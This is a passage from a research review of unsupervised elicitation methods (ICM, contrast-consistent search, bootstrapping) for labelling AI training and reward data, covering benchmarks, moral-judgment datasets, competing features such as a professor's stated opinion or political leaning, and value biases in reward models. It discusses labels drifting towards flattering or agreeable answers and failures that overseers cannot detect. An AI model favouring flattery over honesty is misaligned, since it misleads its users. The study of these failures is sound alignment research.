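| GSM8K | The correct answer, plus a check of the working by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.0% | 78.1% | 75.1% |
| Alpaca | A majority of four raters | 68.0% | 65.5% (one rater per training comparison) | 65.2% |
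| Author gender | What the bloggers reported about themselves | 79.7% | 80.5% | 77.0% |

Without any examples, the models scored about 60% on TruthfulQA, 50% on Alpaca and 48% on GSM8K, so ICM made a large difference. Model size also mattered on TruthfulQA, where ICM fell moderately short of the gold labels with 8 billion parameters and came close to them with 70 billion.

ICM could do well on TruthfulQA without favouring truth over popular opinion. Labels that simply followed the most common belief should often have endorsed the misconceptions in the benchmark, but people also write a great deal to correct misconceptions, and a model could recognise which answers sound like popular myths. The contradiction rule, which drew on the gold labels here, also helped. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that one obviously false answer can settle the labels of several others that the model is unsure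 about. GPT-4o labelled each answer on its own, without this help, which may explain part of its nine-point deficit.

Some of the answers may also have been in Llama's pretraining text. Wen and colleagues can't inspect that text, but they take the low scores without examples as a sign that memorisation contributed little.

On GSM8K, Wen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet check the intermediate steps of each solution against those in the benchmark's solution. So even these labels depend partly on one AI model's judgment, although they have little to do with values.

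### Helpfulness according to sixteen crowdworkers

Alpaca is the only one of the four whose gold labels express preferences. Wen and colleagues probably took these labels from *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), which collected human preferences between answers to Alpaca's requests. The *AlpacaFarm* researchers tested 34 Amazon Mechanical Turk workers on 25 comparisons on which most of the five student authors had agreed. They kept the 16 workers who matched the authors more than 70% of the time, and later dropped one whose choices matched GPT-4's only about half the time. The remaining raters therefore shared the researchers' taste, which makes it harder to tell the developer's intent from the majority's opinion.

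Raters were instructed to consider whether each answer was helpful, natural and accurate, and which one they preferred aesthetically, and then to go by their own judgment. Harm wasn't on the list, but Wen and colleagues asked the model which answer was "more helpful and harmless", so the raters and the model answered slightly different questions.

The raters also disagreed a lot. One rater matched the majority of three others only 66% of the time, while the best GPT-4 prompt that Dubois and colleagues tried matched it 68% of the time. To see how a machine can do better than a person here, suppose each rater independently picks the more popular answer 74% of the time. One rater would then match the majority of three others about 66% of the time, as Dubois and colleagues observed, while a judge who always picked the more popular answer would match it 83% of the time. Real comparisons vary in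 how close they are, but a judge can still beat individual raters just by picking the more popular answer more consistently.

ICM beat human labels by 68.0% to 65.5%, a small margin of about 23 of the 933 test comparisons. The lower figure is the score of a model trained on about 2,000 single human verdicts, not of any one rater. Training averages out some of the raters' quirks, but inconsistent labels still make a pattern harder to learn. ICM's labels all come from one model, so they contain no disagreement between raters. ICM may therefore have won by predicting the crowd's judgments more consistently, even if its labels were no better at identifying what helps people.

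An accuracy of 68% also doesn't require much understanding of helpfulness. Dubois and colleagues found that their raters preferred the longer answer 62% of the time, so a judge who always chose the longer answer would agree with a rater about that often. The raters preferred an answer with a list 69% of the time. A good part of the ICM labels' accuracy could come from features like these.

Logical consistency alone achieves less. Wen and colleagues also tried contrast-consistent search, an earlier method that searches a model's internal activity for a feature that gives opposite answers to contradictory claims. It reached 53% on Alpaca, even though they reported the result from the model's best-performing layer.

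GPT-4o's labels did about as well as the human ones on Alpaca. Wen and colleagues suggest that the human data in its post-training may limit its judgment of helpfulness and harmlessness. Post-training may also have given GPT-4o a different standard for a good answer than these raters used. Because the gold label is the raters' vote, any label that differs from it for this reason counts as an error, even where OpenAI would have agreed with GPT-4o's choice.

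### Guessing an author's gender

The gold label in the blog task is the gender each blogger had stated, so it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the posts. The task is to infer that gender from the writing. Wen and colleagues hired five native English speakers with extensive reading and writing experience. These annotators were right on 60% of the test pairs they saw and 53.8% of the training pairs, while ICM reached about 80%.

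A perfect forecast of the annotators' verdicts would have been only as accurate as the annotators, who were right 60% of the time. The model's labels were 80% accurate, so they must differ from the annotators' on at least a fifth of the pairs and can't be a forecast of what these annotators would say. Pretraining text contains a lot of writing whose author's gender is known or easy to infer, and the model evidently picked up regularities in it that the annotators missed.

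Shrivastava and colleagues found that the search contributed less to this result than it first appears to. In their tests, the pretrained model scored about 75% with no examples, compared with roughly 65% in the original paper. With many gold-labelled examples, it scored about 78%. By their figures, the model beats the annotators almost as clearly without ICM. They aren't sure why their figures differ from the original paper's, though the prompt format may be partly responsible.

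The result shows that a pretrained model doesn't have to rely on what raters would say when its training text contains better evidence. It's less clear what would be better evidence of which answer is more helpful, because there is no equivalent of the blogger's own profile to check against. The labels might still be predictions of some other person's judgment, such as a more careful reader's.

### Errors that follow a pattern

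To test whether it matters which labels are wrong, and not just how many, Wen and colleagues changed labels at random until they had a set exactly as accurate as ICM's. Models that saw ICM's labels in their prompts did substantially better on every benchmark than models that saw the altered set. Wen and colleagues suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task more closely.

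On this explanation, ICM's errors probably follow a rule of their own rather than being random, because ICM chose each label on the basis that the model could predict it from the others. This may help accuracy, but it also affects the values in a reward. Suppose two sets of labels each match the raters on 68% of comparisons, but the first departs from them at random and the second departs from them whenever one answer is blunter. Both get the same benchmark score, yet a reward model trained on the second would learn a consistent attitude to bluntness, whereas one trained on the first would mostly learn a weaker version of the raters' taste.

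### How much a match with human labels proves

Shrivastava and colleagues asked how difficult it is to match training on human labels. They used the untrained model's accuracy without examples as a floor and its accuracy with many gold-labelled examples in the prompt as a ceiling. If the floor were 50% and the ceiling 70%, for instance, a method that reached 65% would recover three quarters of the gap.

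Prompts with randomly labelled examples recovered 53 to 93% of the gap. On Alpaca, a single randomly labelled example brought the model within a percentage point of its accuracy with gold-labelled examples. The labels mattered more on GSM8K, where accuracy levelled off at about 61% with random labels but reached about 68% with gold ones.

The Alpaca result makes it hard to interpret a match between ICM and human labels. If random labels in the prompt work about as well as the raters' real verdicts, the model learns almost nothing from those verdicts about what the raters value. It mainly picks up the form of the task, and its judgments come from what it had already learned. In that case, a method can match the accuracy of human-labelled prompts without conveying anything about people's preferences.

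The stripped-down method that only reuses predictions and enforces the contradiction rule recovered 83 to 100% of the gap. When Shrivastava and colleagues instead fine-tuned models on its labels, those models recovered 91 to 99% of the corresponding gap. This supports the general idea of unsupervised elicitation, since several quite different procedures get similar results without any correct labels.

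However, the parity with human labels depends on the amount of data. Wen and colleagues used about 2,000 training examples, and far more are available for Alpaca and GSM8K. When Shrivastava and colleagues increased the number to about 30,000, fine-tuning on gold labels improved by around 10 points. The unsupervised methods they tested improved less, and in most cases not at all. Some collapsed to 50–55% within one or two passes through the data. Fixing the labels before training prevented the collapse but produced no gain from the extra examples. They didn't test ICM at this scale.

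Their explanation is that a larger training run teaches the model something new, whereas a small one mostly brings out what it has already learned. In mathematics the model might gain skill, but with Alpaca it seems likely that what it learns is at least partly the taste of particular raters, including how much they like long answers and lists. If so, training on 2,000 labels leaves its judgments of helpfulness close to what they were, while training on 30,000 moves them towards the raters' judgments. A developer who wanted those raters' values in the reward would still need to collect labels from them.

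ICM's own figures are less secure than those for the wider family of methods. Shrivastava and colleagues ran the published code with settings that Wen and colleagues had confirmed. Besides the collapse on Alpaca, they saw accuracy on the gender task reach about 65% and then fall to about 60%, compared with the published 80%. Other researchers told them of similar trouble, so they had to use the original paper's figures for their comparisons. Wen and colleagues had also thought at first that their results were too good to be true. They reran the algorithm on a file with no labels in it, and one of them reproduced the findings with separate code on the pretrained version of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method can evidently work, but it may depend on details that the public code doesn't get right.

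### Everyday moral judgments

In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei (2026) applied ICM to questions that are openly about values, using four pretrained models: two sizes of Llama 3.1, Mistral 7B and OLMo2 13B. Their main source was the Commonsense Norm Bank, a collection of about 1.7 million moral judgments from crowdworkers. They sampled 2,024 claims from it for the models to label true or false, such as "It's polite to quit a job with no notice."

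ICM's labels matched at least 81% of the gold labels for all four models. The chat versions did worse, even with many human-labelled examples in the prompt. For three of the four models, fine-tuning on ICM's labels gave slightly better results than fine-tuning on human labels. Alizadeh and colleagues conclude that pretrained models already contain much of the ability to reason morally.

This is less surprising given how the claims were produced. According to *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), which introduced Norm Bank, crowdworkers read short situations from advice columns, Reddit forums and other sources and wrote rules of thumb about them, such as "it is kind to protect the feelings of others". The researchers then used partly automatic methods to reverse each judgment, so that protecting people's feelings became rude. The worker's rule is labelled True and the reversal False, so the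 gold label doesn't record a vote on a disputed moral question. A model can succeed by recognising which of two sentences a person would be likely to write, which is what predicting text trains it to do.

*Can Machines Learn Morality?* also reports that GPT-3, a pretrained model from 2020, got 68% of such claims right without examples and 82% with 30 human-labelled ones, about the same as ICM's lowest result. Delphi, which the researchers trained on Norm Bank itself, reached 98%. Some of Delphi's lead may come from learning what the reversed sentences look like. Still, as with Alpaca, a model seems to learn something from large numbers of human labels that it doesn't supply by itself.

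*Social Chemistry 101* (2020), the source of the rules of thumb, had 137 workers, of whom 89% identified as white and 94% had lived in the United States for ten years or more. *Does Moral Code Have a Moral Code?* (2022) compared Delphi's answers with psychological research on different groups and found that the answers tend to mirror the morality of young, liberal, highly educated Westerners. ICM never saw these workers' labels, so its agreement with them must come from the pretrained models and the wording of the task. This agreement doesn't show that the models favour that group's morality in particular, because some claims would get the same answer from nearly any population. For example, most people almost anywhere would presumably reject the idea that it's polite to quit without notice.

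### Where moral agreement is weakest

Alizadeh and colleagues also used ETHICS, a benchmark built around several moral theories (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020, *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*). ICM did best on the commonsense scenarios, in which a narrator describes an action, such as feeding expired meat to a neighbour's dog, and the model judges whether it was clearly wrong. Accuracy rose from 65% without examples to 86% with ICM for the smaller Llama, and from 67% to 96% for Mistral. On questions of duty and justice, the larger Llama's accuracy rose from just under 80% to 94%.

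The utilitarian questions were the hardest for every model. The smaller Llama went from 52% to 60%, Mistral from 49% to 60%, and the larger Llama from 76% to 82%. For each question, the model has to choose the more pleasant of two scenarios. This doesn't require weighing consequences across many people, which Alizadeh and colleagues proposed as the source of the difficulty. In one pair, the narrator plays hide and seek with a little brother, who either giggles every time he is caught or gets tired enough to nap without whining. Hendrycks and colleagues told workers to rank such scenarios by how pleasant they'd be for the person in them, from the point of view of "a typical person from the US".

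The low scores may therefore have more to do with taste than with utilitarianism. Nobody did anything wrong in either version of the game, and a reader has to guess which small pleasure an average American would prefer. Alpaca, the original benchmark on which ICM also scored lowest, has similar comparisons. Both answers may be acceptable, and the label records which one people liked more. Most comparisons used to train an assistant are probably closer to these than to the case of the expired meat. The prompt's wording may also have made the task harder, since it began with a question about which statement was "more useful" and then presented a claim about which was more pleasant.

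The improvements over zero-shot accuracy also need some caution. Alizadeh and colleagues compared ICM with models that saw no examples, with chat models and with training on human labels, but not with prompts containing random labels, which had recovered much of the gap on the earlier benchmarks. Some of Mistral's rise from 67% to 96% might come from seeing the format of the task, although format alone is unlikely to explain a gain this large.

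### Rights for every group

Another test takes its gold labels from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. It combines 38 statements based on the declaration with 213 social groups to make 8,094 claims, such as "poor people have the right to own property". The expected label is the same for every group, and any other answer counts as evidence of bias. ICM's labels differed from the expected ones on 4.1% of the claims on average, compared with 11.97% for the pretrained models without examples and 9.85% for the chat models. These errors fell by more than 60% for categories such as race and socioeconomic status, and fell least for religion, sexual orientation and gender identity.

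The gold label in this test is a stated ideal, so it is closer to a developer's intent than to a poll. Agreement is still hard to interpret, because a claim that people "have" a right can be read as an ideal or as a fact. People from some countries do not in practice have the right to leave them, so a model may be describing the world correctly when it labels as False a claim that they do. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* tested both wordings on Delphi, which failed on 1.3% of claims that people "have" a right and 0.2% of claims that they "should have" it. Alizadeh and colleagues also saw fewer failures with "should" in all their models.

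The failure rate also depends on the balance of True and False labels. In the plain wording, 31 of the 38 statements should be labelled True, and the other seven, which describe abuses such as slavery or torture, should be labelled False. Labelling everything True would fail on 18% of the claims, so ICM must have done more than that if its 4.1% failure rate refers to this wording, as it appears to. In the "should" wording, the seven abuses become statements that people should not suffer them, so every claim is true and labelling everything True would give a perfect score. Because coherence methods tend to drift towards uniform labels, a low failure rate on the "should" claims is weak evidence that a model respects rights.

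### A reward model for moral judgments

Alizadeh and colleagues also built a reward from the Norm Bank labels. They used ICM to label 4,000 examples, trained a first reward model on them, and used that model to label the rest of a training set of about 199,000. A final reward model, trained on the full set, agreed with 71.3 to 75.4% of the gold labels in held-out data, close to the result for a reward model trained on human labels. ICM's own labels had reached 81% or more on the smaller sample. The final model's agreement may be lower because the first reward model learned mistakes in the ICM labels and repeated them in the rest of the training set.

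The researchers then trained two assistants by reinforcement learning, one with each reward model. In direct comparisons after 10,000 episodes, the assistant trained with the unsupervised reward won 71.7% of the time. The paper doesn't identify who or what chose the winners. If the unsupervised reward model chose them, the result would mainly show that training had raised the scores that model gave the assistant. Choices made by a panel of people would be evidence of what those people liked, which might still differ from what a developer intended.

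### When intent and majority opinion coincide

The preference and moral benchmarks exclude much of the disagreement by design. Dubois and colleagues chose raters who agreed with them, and Norm Bank pairs ordinary rules with their reversals. Hendrycks and colleagues discarded scenarios on which workers disagreed, and avoided divisive subjects such as mercy killing and capital punishment. This makes sense for measuring accuracy, because a label that half the raters reject is a poor standard of correctness. But it leaves few examples on which a developer who wants decent conduct would disagree with most raters, or with most people who write about these subjects.

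ICM's agreement with human labels on the commonsense scenarios is evidence that pretrained models have an ordinary concept of wrongdoing and that a short question can direct them to it. If either were false, agreement should have stayed near 50%. In clear cases, the wording of the question and a consistent set of examples are apparently enough to direct a model to the intended concept.

But agreement can't show which candidate source the labels follow. Suppose a developer's intent and the majority's verdict differ on 2% of Alpaca's test comparisons, or about 19 of the 933. Labels that followed the intent perfectly would score 98%, and those that followed the majority perfectly would score 100%. ICM's 68% is so far below both that its labels could be an imperfect version of either. Higher accuracy would help distinguish the two only once errors were about as rare as the disputed cases. Until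 then, how a method labels the disputed cases is more informative.

Benchmarks also tend to treat the majority view in one population as everyone's view. *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) describes experiments in which ICM labelled opinion-survey questions from the point of view of people in different countries. Agreement was lowest for Nigeria, Indonesia and Britain, and began at roughly 50% for Nigeria. When the researchers added four human labels for each country, on the questions where the model was least certain, accuracy for Nigeria rose by more than 30 points, while the coherence scores fell. The labels with the highest coherence scores were therefore not the ones that best matched Nigerian opinion.

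## Tests in which the candidate sources disagree

On most benchmark questions, the developer and the raters would choose the same label, and most of the training text would support it. But a few research groups have built datasets in which the label they want differs from the one most natural for a model.

### A private taste in poems

Wen and colleagues built one such dataset to show a limit of their own method, ICM. They imagined a developer who prefers poems about the sun. They had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write pairs of poems, filtered them so that only one poem in each pair mentioned the word "sun", and counted that poem as the better one. The prompt asked only which poem was better. With the 70-billion-parameter Llama model, ICM did no better than random guessing.

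A human critic with the same instructions would have done no better. The model can surely recognise the word "sun", but neither the task nor the ICM score connects it with "better". If a prompt contained a hundred pairs labelled in favour of the poem that mentions the sun, a model could probably spot the pattern and predict the next label, so these labels might score quite well. But labels in favour of the other poem would be about as predictable and just as free of contradictions, so even a search through every possible set of labels would give no reason to choose the developer's.

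The test therefore shows that unsupervised elicitation can't find a preference that the developer keeps private. It is much weaker evidence about what happens when another concept competes with the developer's, because the test set no particular concept against the sun. An accuracy near 50% means only that the labels had no relation to the sun. They may well have followed an ordinary idea of a good poem, which would be fairly harmless to reward.

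### A loss that any feature can satisfy

In *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) were the first to show systematically that a method can find a competing feature instead of the intended one. They studied contrast-consistent search (CCS), the older method that reached 53% on Alpaca. Collin Burns and colleagues introduced CCS in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022).

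CCS ignores what the model writes and looks at its activations, the numbers the network computes internally on the way to a prediction. From a question such as "Are cats mammals?" it makes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and records the activations for each. It then subtracts the average for all the "Yes" texts from each "Yes" text, and does the same for "No", since otherwise the final word would be the most obvious difference between the two. A probe, which is a small classifier, turns the activations for each text into a number p between 0 and 1, intended as the probability that the text is true. Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the questions:

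[p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term measures consistency and is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by outputting 0.5 every time, so the second term rewards confidence and is zero only when one of the probabilities is 0. Neither term requires labels. The 2022 paper's argument was that truth has this structure and few other features in a language model are likely to share it.

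Farquhar and colleagues proved that a probe for any yes/no feature of the questions can reach the lowest possible loss. Suppose h is any rule that gives each question a 1 or a 0, for instance according to whether it has an even number of letters, and the probe outputs h for the "Yes" text and 1 − h for the "No" text. When h is 1, the loss is [1 − (1 − 0)]² + min{1, 0}² = 0, and when h is 0, it is [0 − (1 − 1)]² + min{0, 1}² = 0. The loss can't be negative, so a probe that tracks whether the number of letters is even does as well on it as a perfect probe for truth.

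A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Suppose a probe gives 0.8 to "Yes" and 0.3 to "No". Changing these to 0.2 and 0.7 reverses the verdict, but the loss stays the same, provided the confidence term treats values near 1 like values near 0 (a correction Farquhar and colleagues made to the original formula). Reversing the verdicts on the right questions can therefore turn any probe into one for any other classification without changing the loss.

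These theorems describe what the loss permits. They don't show that training will find a probe that counts letters, and a probe as simple as CCS's may be unable to express that rule. The probe that training finds depends on the model, the prompt and the training procedure, none of which guarantees that it will track truth. ICM's contradiction rule similarly doesn't guarantee that its labels are true.

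### Banana, shed and Alice

Farquhar and colleagues tested which features a probe picks up in practice, using film reviews that it should sort into positive and negative. Their main model was Chinchilla, a pretrained model with 70 billion parameters. Besides CCS, they tried two standard techniques that use no labels. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction in which the activations vary most, and k-means divides the activations into two clusters.

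In one experiment, researchers randomly added the word "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each prompt. CCS, PCA and k-means had all sorted the unaltered reviews well, but their accuracy fell to 50% with the added words. PCA and k-means mostly sorted the reviews by the added word. Many of the CCS probes did so perfectly, but others didn't, even though the probes differed only in their random starting values.

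Real data rarely has such an arbitrary marker, so the next experiment used an opinion. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert whose answers everyone copies, and included a randomly chosen statement that she thought the review was positive or negative. The methods predicted Alice's opinion accurately and the tone of the review badly. One mention of her view was enough to produce this effect in Chinchilla and an older model, T5. A version of T5 with extra training to follow instructions needed several repetitions before the effect was as clear.

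This resembles the human simulator, which outputs what a person would conclude instead of what is true. But Farquhar and colleagues point out that the probe might only detect whether Alice's opinion matches the proposed label, since the words "positive" and "negative" appear in both.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. Alice sorts short texts by topic. She answers the sample questions correctly, except that she always gives the wrong topic for companies because she dislikes capitalism. The probe then has to classify a new text that she hasn't classified. On Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS probes gave Alice's wrong answer for companies while remaining accurate on other topics. PCA and k-means probes mostly gave the right answer, as did probes on the instruction-trained T5. A probe can evidently pick up the answer a described person would give, but in this subtler test, whether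 it did so depended on the method, the model and the random starting point.

Farquhar and colleagues expected later methods to have the same problem. Representing what different political groups, cultures and famous people believe helps a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs is roughly consistent, so further consistency requirements wouldn't exclude it. They also found that CCS and PCA usually made similar predictions, although PCA ignores consistency, which suggests that the consistency term contributed little.

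Wen and colleagues respond that ICM addresses the problem through mutual predictability. Mutual predictability clearly helps on benchmarks, where ICM beats CCS by a wide margin. But if a prompt contains many examples whose labels all match Alice's stated opinion, the next label is very easy to predict. Labels that always agreed with her could get close to the highest possible P(D), so the score alone does not protect against them. Neither group tested whether ICM's search would settle on such labels.

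### Professors, politicians and online comments

The closest available test is in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, which Callum Canavan, Aditya Shrivastava and colleagues published in February 2026. They wanted competing features that could plausibly occur in real data. For most of these tests they used the pretrained Llama 3.1 8B model.

Some of the methods prompt the model with no examples, with randomly labelled examples, or with "bootstrapped" examples, which are the model's own answers from the previous round. Others train probes, including CCS and PCA. Another probe is trained on an easy task with known answers, judging whether one number is larger than another, in the hope that it will also work on harder tasks.

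The tests used bootstrapping in place of ICM, because Shrivastava and colleagues had found that the two gave labels of similar accuracy on standard benchmarks. Bootstrapping is also much faster, taking about 40 minutes to label 1,000 examples. Both methods feed a model's own judgments back into its prompts, so they may well fail in similar ways. But bootstrapping doesn't explicitly maximise mutual predictability, so any conclusion about ICM is an inference from the bootstrapping results.

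| Data | What the prompt asked for | Competing feature | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs of school maths solutions | The more correct solution | A professor's agreement with one of them | Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy |
| The same pairs | The more correct solution | Extra punctuation in one of them | Most methods stayed within 5 points |
| The same pairs | The more correct solution | One of them in the past or future tense | Most methods stayed within 2 points |
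| Political statements | Factual correctness | Political leaning | All methods except ensembles of PCA probes followed leaning more closely |
| Comments on news sites | Sexual explicitness | Toxicity | All methods except bootstrapping followed toxicity about as closely or more closely |

In the maths test, the prompt said that the user wasn't sure but a professor had given a particular answer. That answer matched one of the two solutions, chosen at random, so the remark carried no information about which was correct. Canavan and colleagues suspect that the remark did more damage than punctuation or tense because it was more salient to the model.

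Unlike an exclamation mark, a professor's opinion is also evidence about the answer. In ordinary writing, professors are usually right about school maths, so a good predictor of text should give their opinions some weight, as would most human readers. When the professor is wrong, the developer still wants the correct solution, but the text distribution and predicted human judgment both point towards the professor's. Users often mention what they or some authority believe, and a reward model trained on labels like these might learn to favour answers that agree with those beliefs.

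The political statements come from the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Leaning and accuracy are uncorrelated in this dataset, so sorting by leaning alone would judge accuracy correctly only half the time. Salience may not be the only reason the sorting followed leaning rather than accuracy. Checking a politician's claim about last year's state budget is hard for a model of this size, whereas the claim's wording often reveals which side it comes from. The model may therefore have had little knowledge of the statements' accuracy for any method to elicit.

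The comments give a more hopeful result for ICM, since bootstrapping, the method most similar to it, was the only one that resisted toxicity. But bootstrapping followed political leaning, as nearly all the other methods did. This may be because explicitness is visible in a comment's own words, while the accuracy of a political statement depends on facts outside it.

The researchers helped the unsupervised probes by using gold labels to choose which end of a probe's scale meant "true", since the scores alone don't show this. They also picked the layer of the network on which CCS had worked best on unmodified maths problems. A developer with no labels would have to guess at both choices.

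### Political opinions scored like sums

A test in the same paper comes closer to the judgments that go into an assistant's reward. Using the larger Llama 3.1 model, with 70 billion parameters, the researchers mixed maths solutions with political opinions that have no objectively correct answer, such as the view that the law should treat the right to bear arms as a fundamental part of personal liberty. A good method would give correct solutions very high truth scores, incorrect ones very low scores, and opinions something in between.

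They measured how far each method achieved this with a ratio. If G is the set of scores for maths and P the set for politics, with averages μ_G and μ_P, then

relative confidence on maths = ½Var(G) / [½Var(G) + ½Var(P) + ¼(μ_G − μ_P)²]

Var is the variance, which measures how widely the scores are spread. The ratio is 0.5 if the two sets have identical distributions, and it approaches 1 if the political scores all cluster around the maths average. Every unsupervised or easy-to-hard method scored below 0.6. If the two averages were equal, a ratio of 0.6 would mean the political scores were spread about 80% as widely as the maths scores.

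Poor performance on maths doesn't fully explain this, since some of the methods scored a randomly chosen correct solution above a randomly chosen incorrect one more than 80% of the time. A few methods did badly because they had learned to tell maths from politics, which the artificial mixture made easy. Others treated opinions as ordinary facts. *3 Challenges and 2 Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026), a short summary of the work, reports that bootstrapping ended up marking all the politically liberal answers as correct.

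The developer in this test wanted politically neutral labels, but the method produced labels that favored one side. Bootstrapping may have exaggerated a much weaker tendency. Suppose a model at first marks 60% of liberal claims True and 45% of conservative ones. The examples in the next round's prompts then tilt slightly to the left, which makes the tilt a little easier to copy, and further rounds could turn it into a fixed rule. ICM might also exaggerate a small tilt, because "liberal claims are True" and "conservative claims are True" are both very predictable ways to label such a dataset, and the initial tilt might determine which one it settles on.

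The source of this tilt is unclear. The model might have picked up the attitude most common in its training text, or predicted what a particular group of people would say. The wording of the claims might also have mattered, since GPT-4o mini had rewritten them to fit the format of the maths problems. The result is good evidence that the labels didn't follow the developer's intent, but it doesn't distinguish between the other two candidates.

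### Ensembles and easy labelled tasks

Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies. The first combined many probes into an ensemble, in the hope that at least one had found the right concept even if the most salient concept was wrong. They used 128 or 256 probes, taken either at random or from the successive directions that PCA finds. In one version, a new probe joins the ensemble unchanged if it agrees with the existing members on more than half of the examples. Otherwise, its answers are reversed before it joins.

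The second remedy was to add labelled examples of an easy task, comparing numbers. Unsupervised methods find concepts that stand out in the data, and the easy labels might exclude those unrelated to truth. The researchers trained a probe on the CCS loss and the number comparisons at the same time. They also combined the two remedies by giving more weight to ensemble members that did well on the number comparisons.

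Neither remedy was reliable. PCA ensembles were the only methods to favour factual accuracy over political leaning, but they failed on the online comments. No method raised relative confidence above 0.6 on the mixture of maths and politics. The researchers also tried an existing technique that groups similar activations and normalises each group separately, but it didn't appreciably reduce the effect of the professor's opinion.

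Easy labels would be harder to use for values than for truth. Number comparisons can help identify truth because "larger than" has a right answer regardless of anyone's taste. The equivalent for helpfulness would be comparisons with an obvious winner, such as a clear answer against gibberish. The developer, the raters and most writers would agree on nearly all of these, so the labels couldn't show whose values a probe was following. The simple cases in the SmartVault example have the same limitation.

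Labels on disputed comparisons would help more. If an ensemble contained one probe that favoured honesty and another that favoured flattery, a few labelled comparisons between an honest answer and a flattering one could distinguish them. One way to pick such comparisons is to ask people about the items on which a model is least certain, but this might miss the ones that matter if the model is as confident about opinions as about arithmetic.

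### Failures that give no warning

The researchers found all of these failures because they had gold labels for the test data or had inserted the competing feature themselves. A developer who uses unsupervised elicitation because no reliable labels exist has neither gold labels nor a known competing feature to check for. The figures ICM produces are no substitute, since labels for the wrong concept can get the highest score, as the raters' labels could in the example with 100 comparisons.

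Success on standard benchmarks can add to the false confidence, since they mostly lack a strong competing feature. Canavan and colleagues give the example of using unsupervised elicitation to detect AI systems that break the law in ways people wouldn't notice. Nobody could check the labels, so people might not discover that the method was inadequate until it failed catastrophically. With a chat assistant, the failure would probably be more gradual. Users might find it somewhat too agreeable, and if they like being agreed with, their ratings wouldn't reveal a problem.

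Some checks need no gold labels. Farquhar and colleagues propose inserting an irrelevant feature into the prompts and checking whether the classifications follow it. A developer could also ask two questions that should have different answers. On the political statements, most methods returned labels close to the statements' political leaning whether the prompt asked about leaning or accuracy, and a developer could notice this by comparing the two sets of labels. But both checks require the developer to think of the competing feature first.

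Reading a random sample of the labels doesn't require this, but rare cases are easy to miss. If 2% of the comparisons pair a flattering answer with an honest one, a sample of 200 would contain about four of them. The person reading the sample might also prefer the flattering answers.

In the discussion of Shrivastava and colleagues' post, one reader worried that developers would settle for the smallest fix that passed the latest test, such as adding training data in which a tenth of the examples concern the known problem. Someone replied that a method that solved 90% of the problem across many demanding tests, including tests built by other people, would be well worth using wherever a 90% solution helps. That seems reasonable as long as the tests cover the features that matter in real use, but that is hard to confirm without gold labels.

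### Whether a clearer question would help

In the poem test, the developer could have asked which poem mentions the sun. Many disagreements between a developer and a model might also come from vague wording, and there is some evidence that better wording helps. Farquhar and colleagues told the model to interpret each question literally and avoid common myths. On TruthfulQA, the instruction made the unsupervised methods more accurate with Chinchilla, whether or not the prompt attributed it to a fictional professor. The effect was less systematic with the T5 models.

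They regard this as a weakness, because a method that detected truth shouldn't need the instruction, and a developer has no principled way to choose among wordings. The objection is weaker for values, since a developer has to specify somewhere what "helpful" means.

Naming the people whose preferences count can also help. In *Coherence Maximization Improves Pluralistic Alignment*, ICM labelled pairs of answers from the viewpoint of four kinds of user, including one who wants direct, concise facts and one who wants an empathetic coach. A chat model given these labels as examples picked the user's preferred answer 78.7% of the time, compared with 79.2% when given gold labels.

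However, the prompts in Canavan and colleagues' tests were already clear. One asked whether "the given political statement is factually correct", and the labels still followed political leaning. This may be partly because the question is the same in every prompt. PCA and CCS pick out differences between examples, so a fixed question can affect their results only by changing how the model processes each statement. With bootstrapping or ICM, the prompt also contains many labelled examples, which can outweigh one line of instructions. If the early labels happen to follow political leaning, every later prompt contains strong evidence that the task is about leaning.

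The four kinds of user wanted different styles of answer, and style is easy to see in the answers themselves. A clear question probably works best when the feature it names already stands out in the data. If so, a developer who wants to reward unwelcome honesty should pay as much attention to which answers are compared as to how the question is worded. If two answers are equally long, polite and confident, but one is honest and the other flattering, the model has fewer other features to sort by. The answers would still differ in whether they agree with the user, and a model could consistently favor either agreement or disagreement when labeling them.

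## Reward models built on different pretrained models

If pretraining text shapes a reward's values, changing the pretrained model should change them even when the preference data and training settings stay the same. Public reward models can be used to test this because developers usually build them from existing language models. They replace the part that outputs next-token probabilities with one that outputs a single score, then train the result on comparisons.

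### Freedom and love

*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compares ten leading open reward models, six built on Meta's Llama 3 family and four on Google's Gemma 2. It follows up an earlier study that scored every token in the models' vocabularies as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" One Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to variants of "Love". A Llama-based model that the same developer trained on the same preference data gave its highest scores to variants of "Freedom".

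To see whether this was a general pattern, the researchers wrote 54 versions of the question, half about the best thing and half about the worst. They scored and ranked words from two dictionaries that psychologists use to analyse texts, rather than the whole vocabulary. They used 263 words from the first dictionary, which covers "agency", meaning individual goals and achievement ("success", "skills"), and "communion", meaning relationships with other people ("love", "friends"). They used 2,040 words from the second, which covers moral concepts such as care, fairness and authority.

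The Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based models did as answers to questions about the best thing, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The differences were medium-sized (Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43), with averages about 0.4 standard deviations apart. The pattern reversed for questions about the worst thing.

The reversal matters because a model might score "freedom" highly just for being a plausible answer to any one-word question. The word would then rank high for both the best thing and the worst thing. The moral dictionary did less well on this check. Care words showed the same pattern as communion words, but authority words ranked higher with Llama for both kinds of question, and loyalty and sanctity words ranked higher with Gemma for both. These differences may reflect how plausible the words are to each model more than they reflect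 its preferences.

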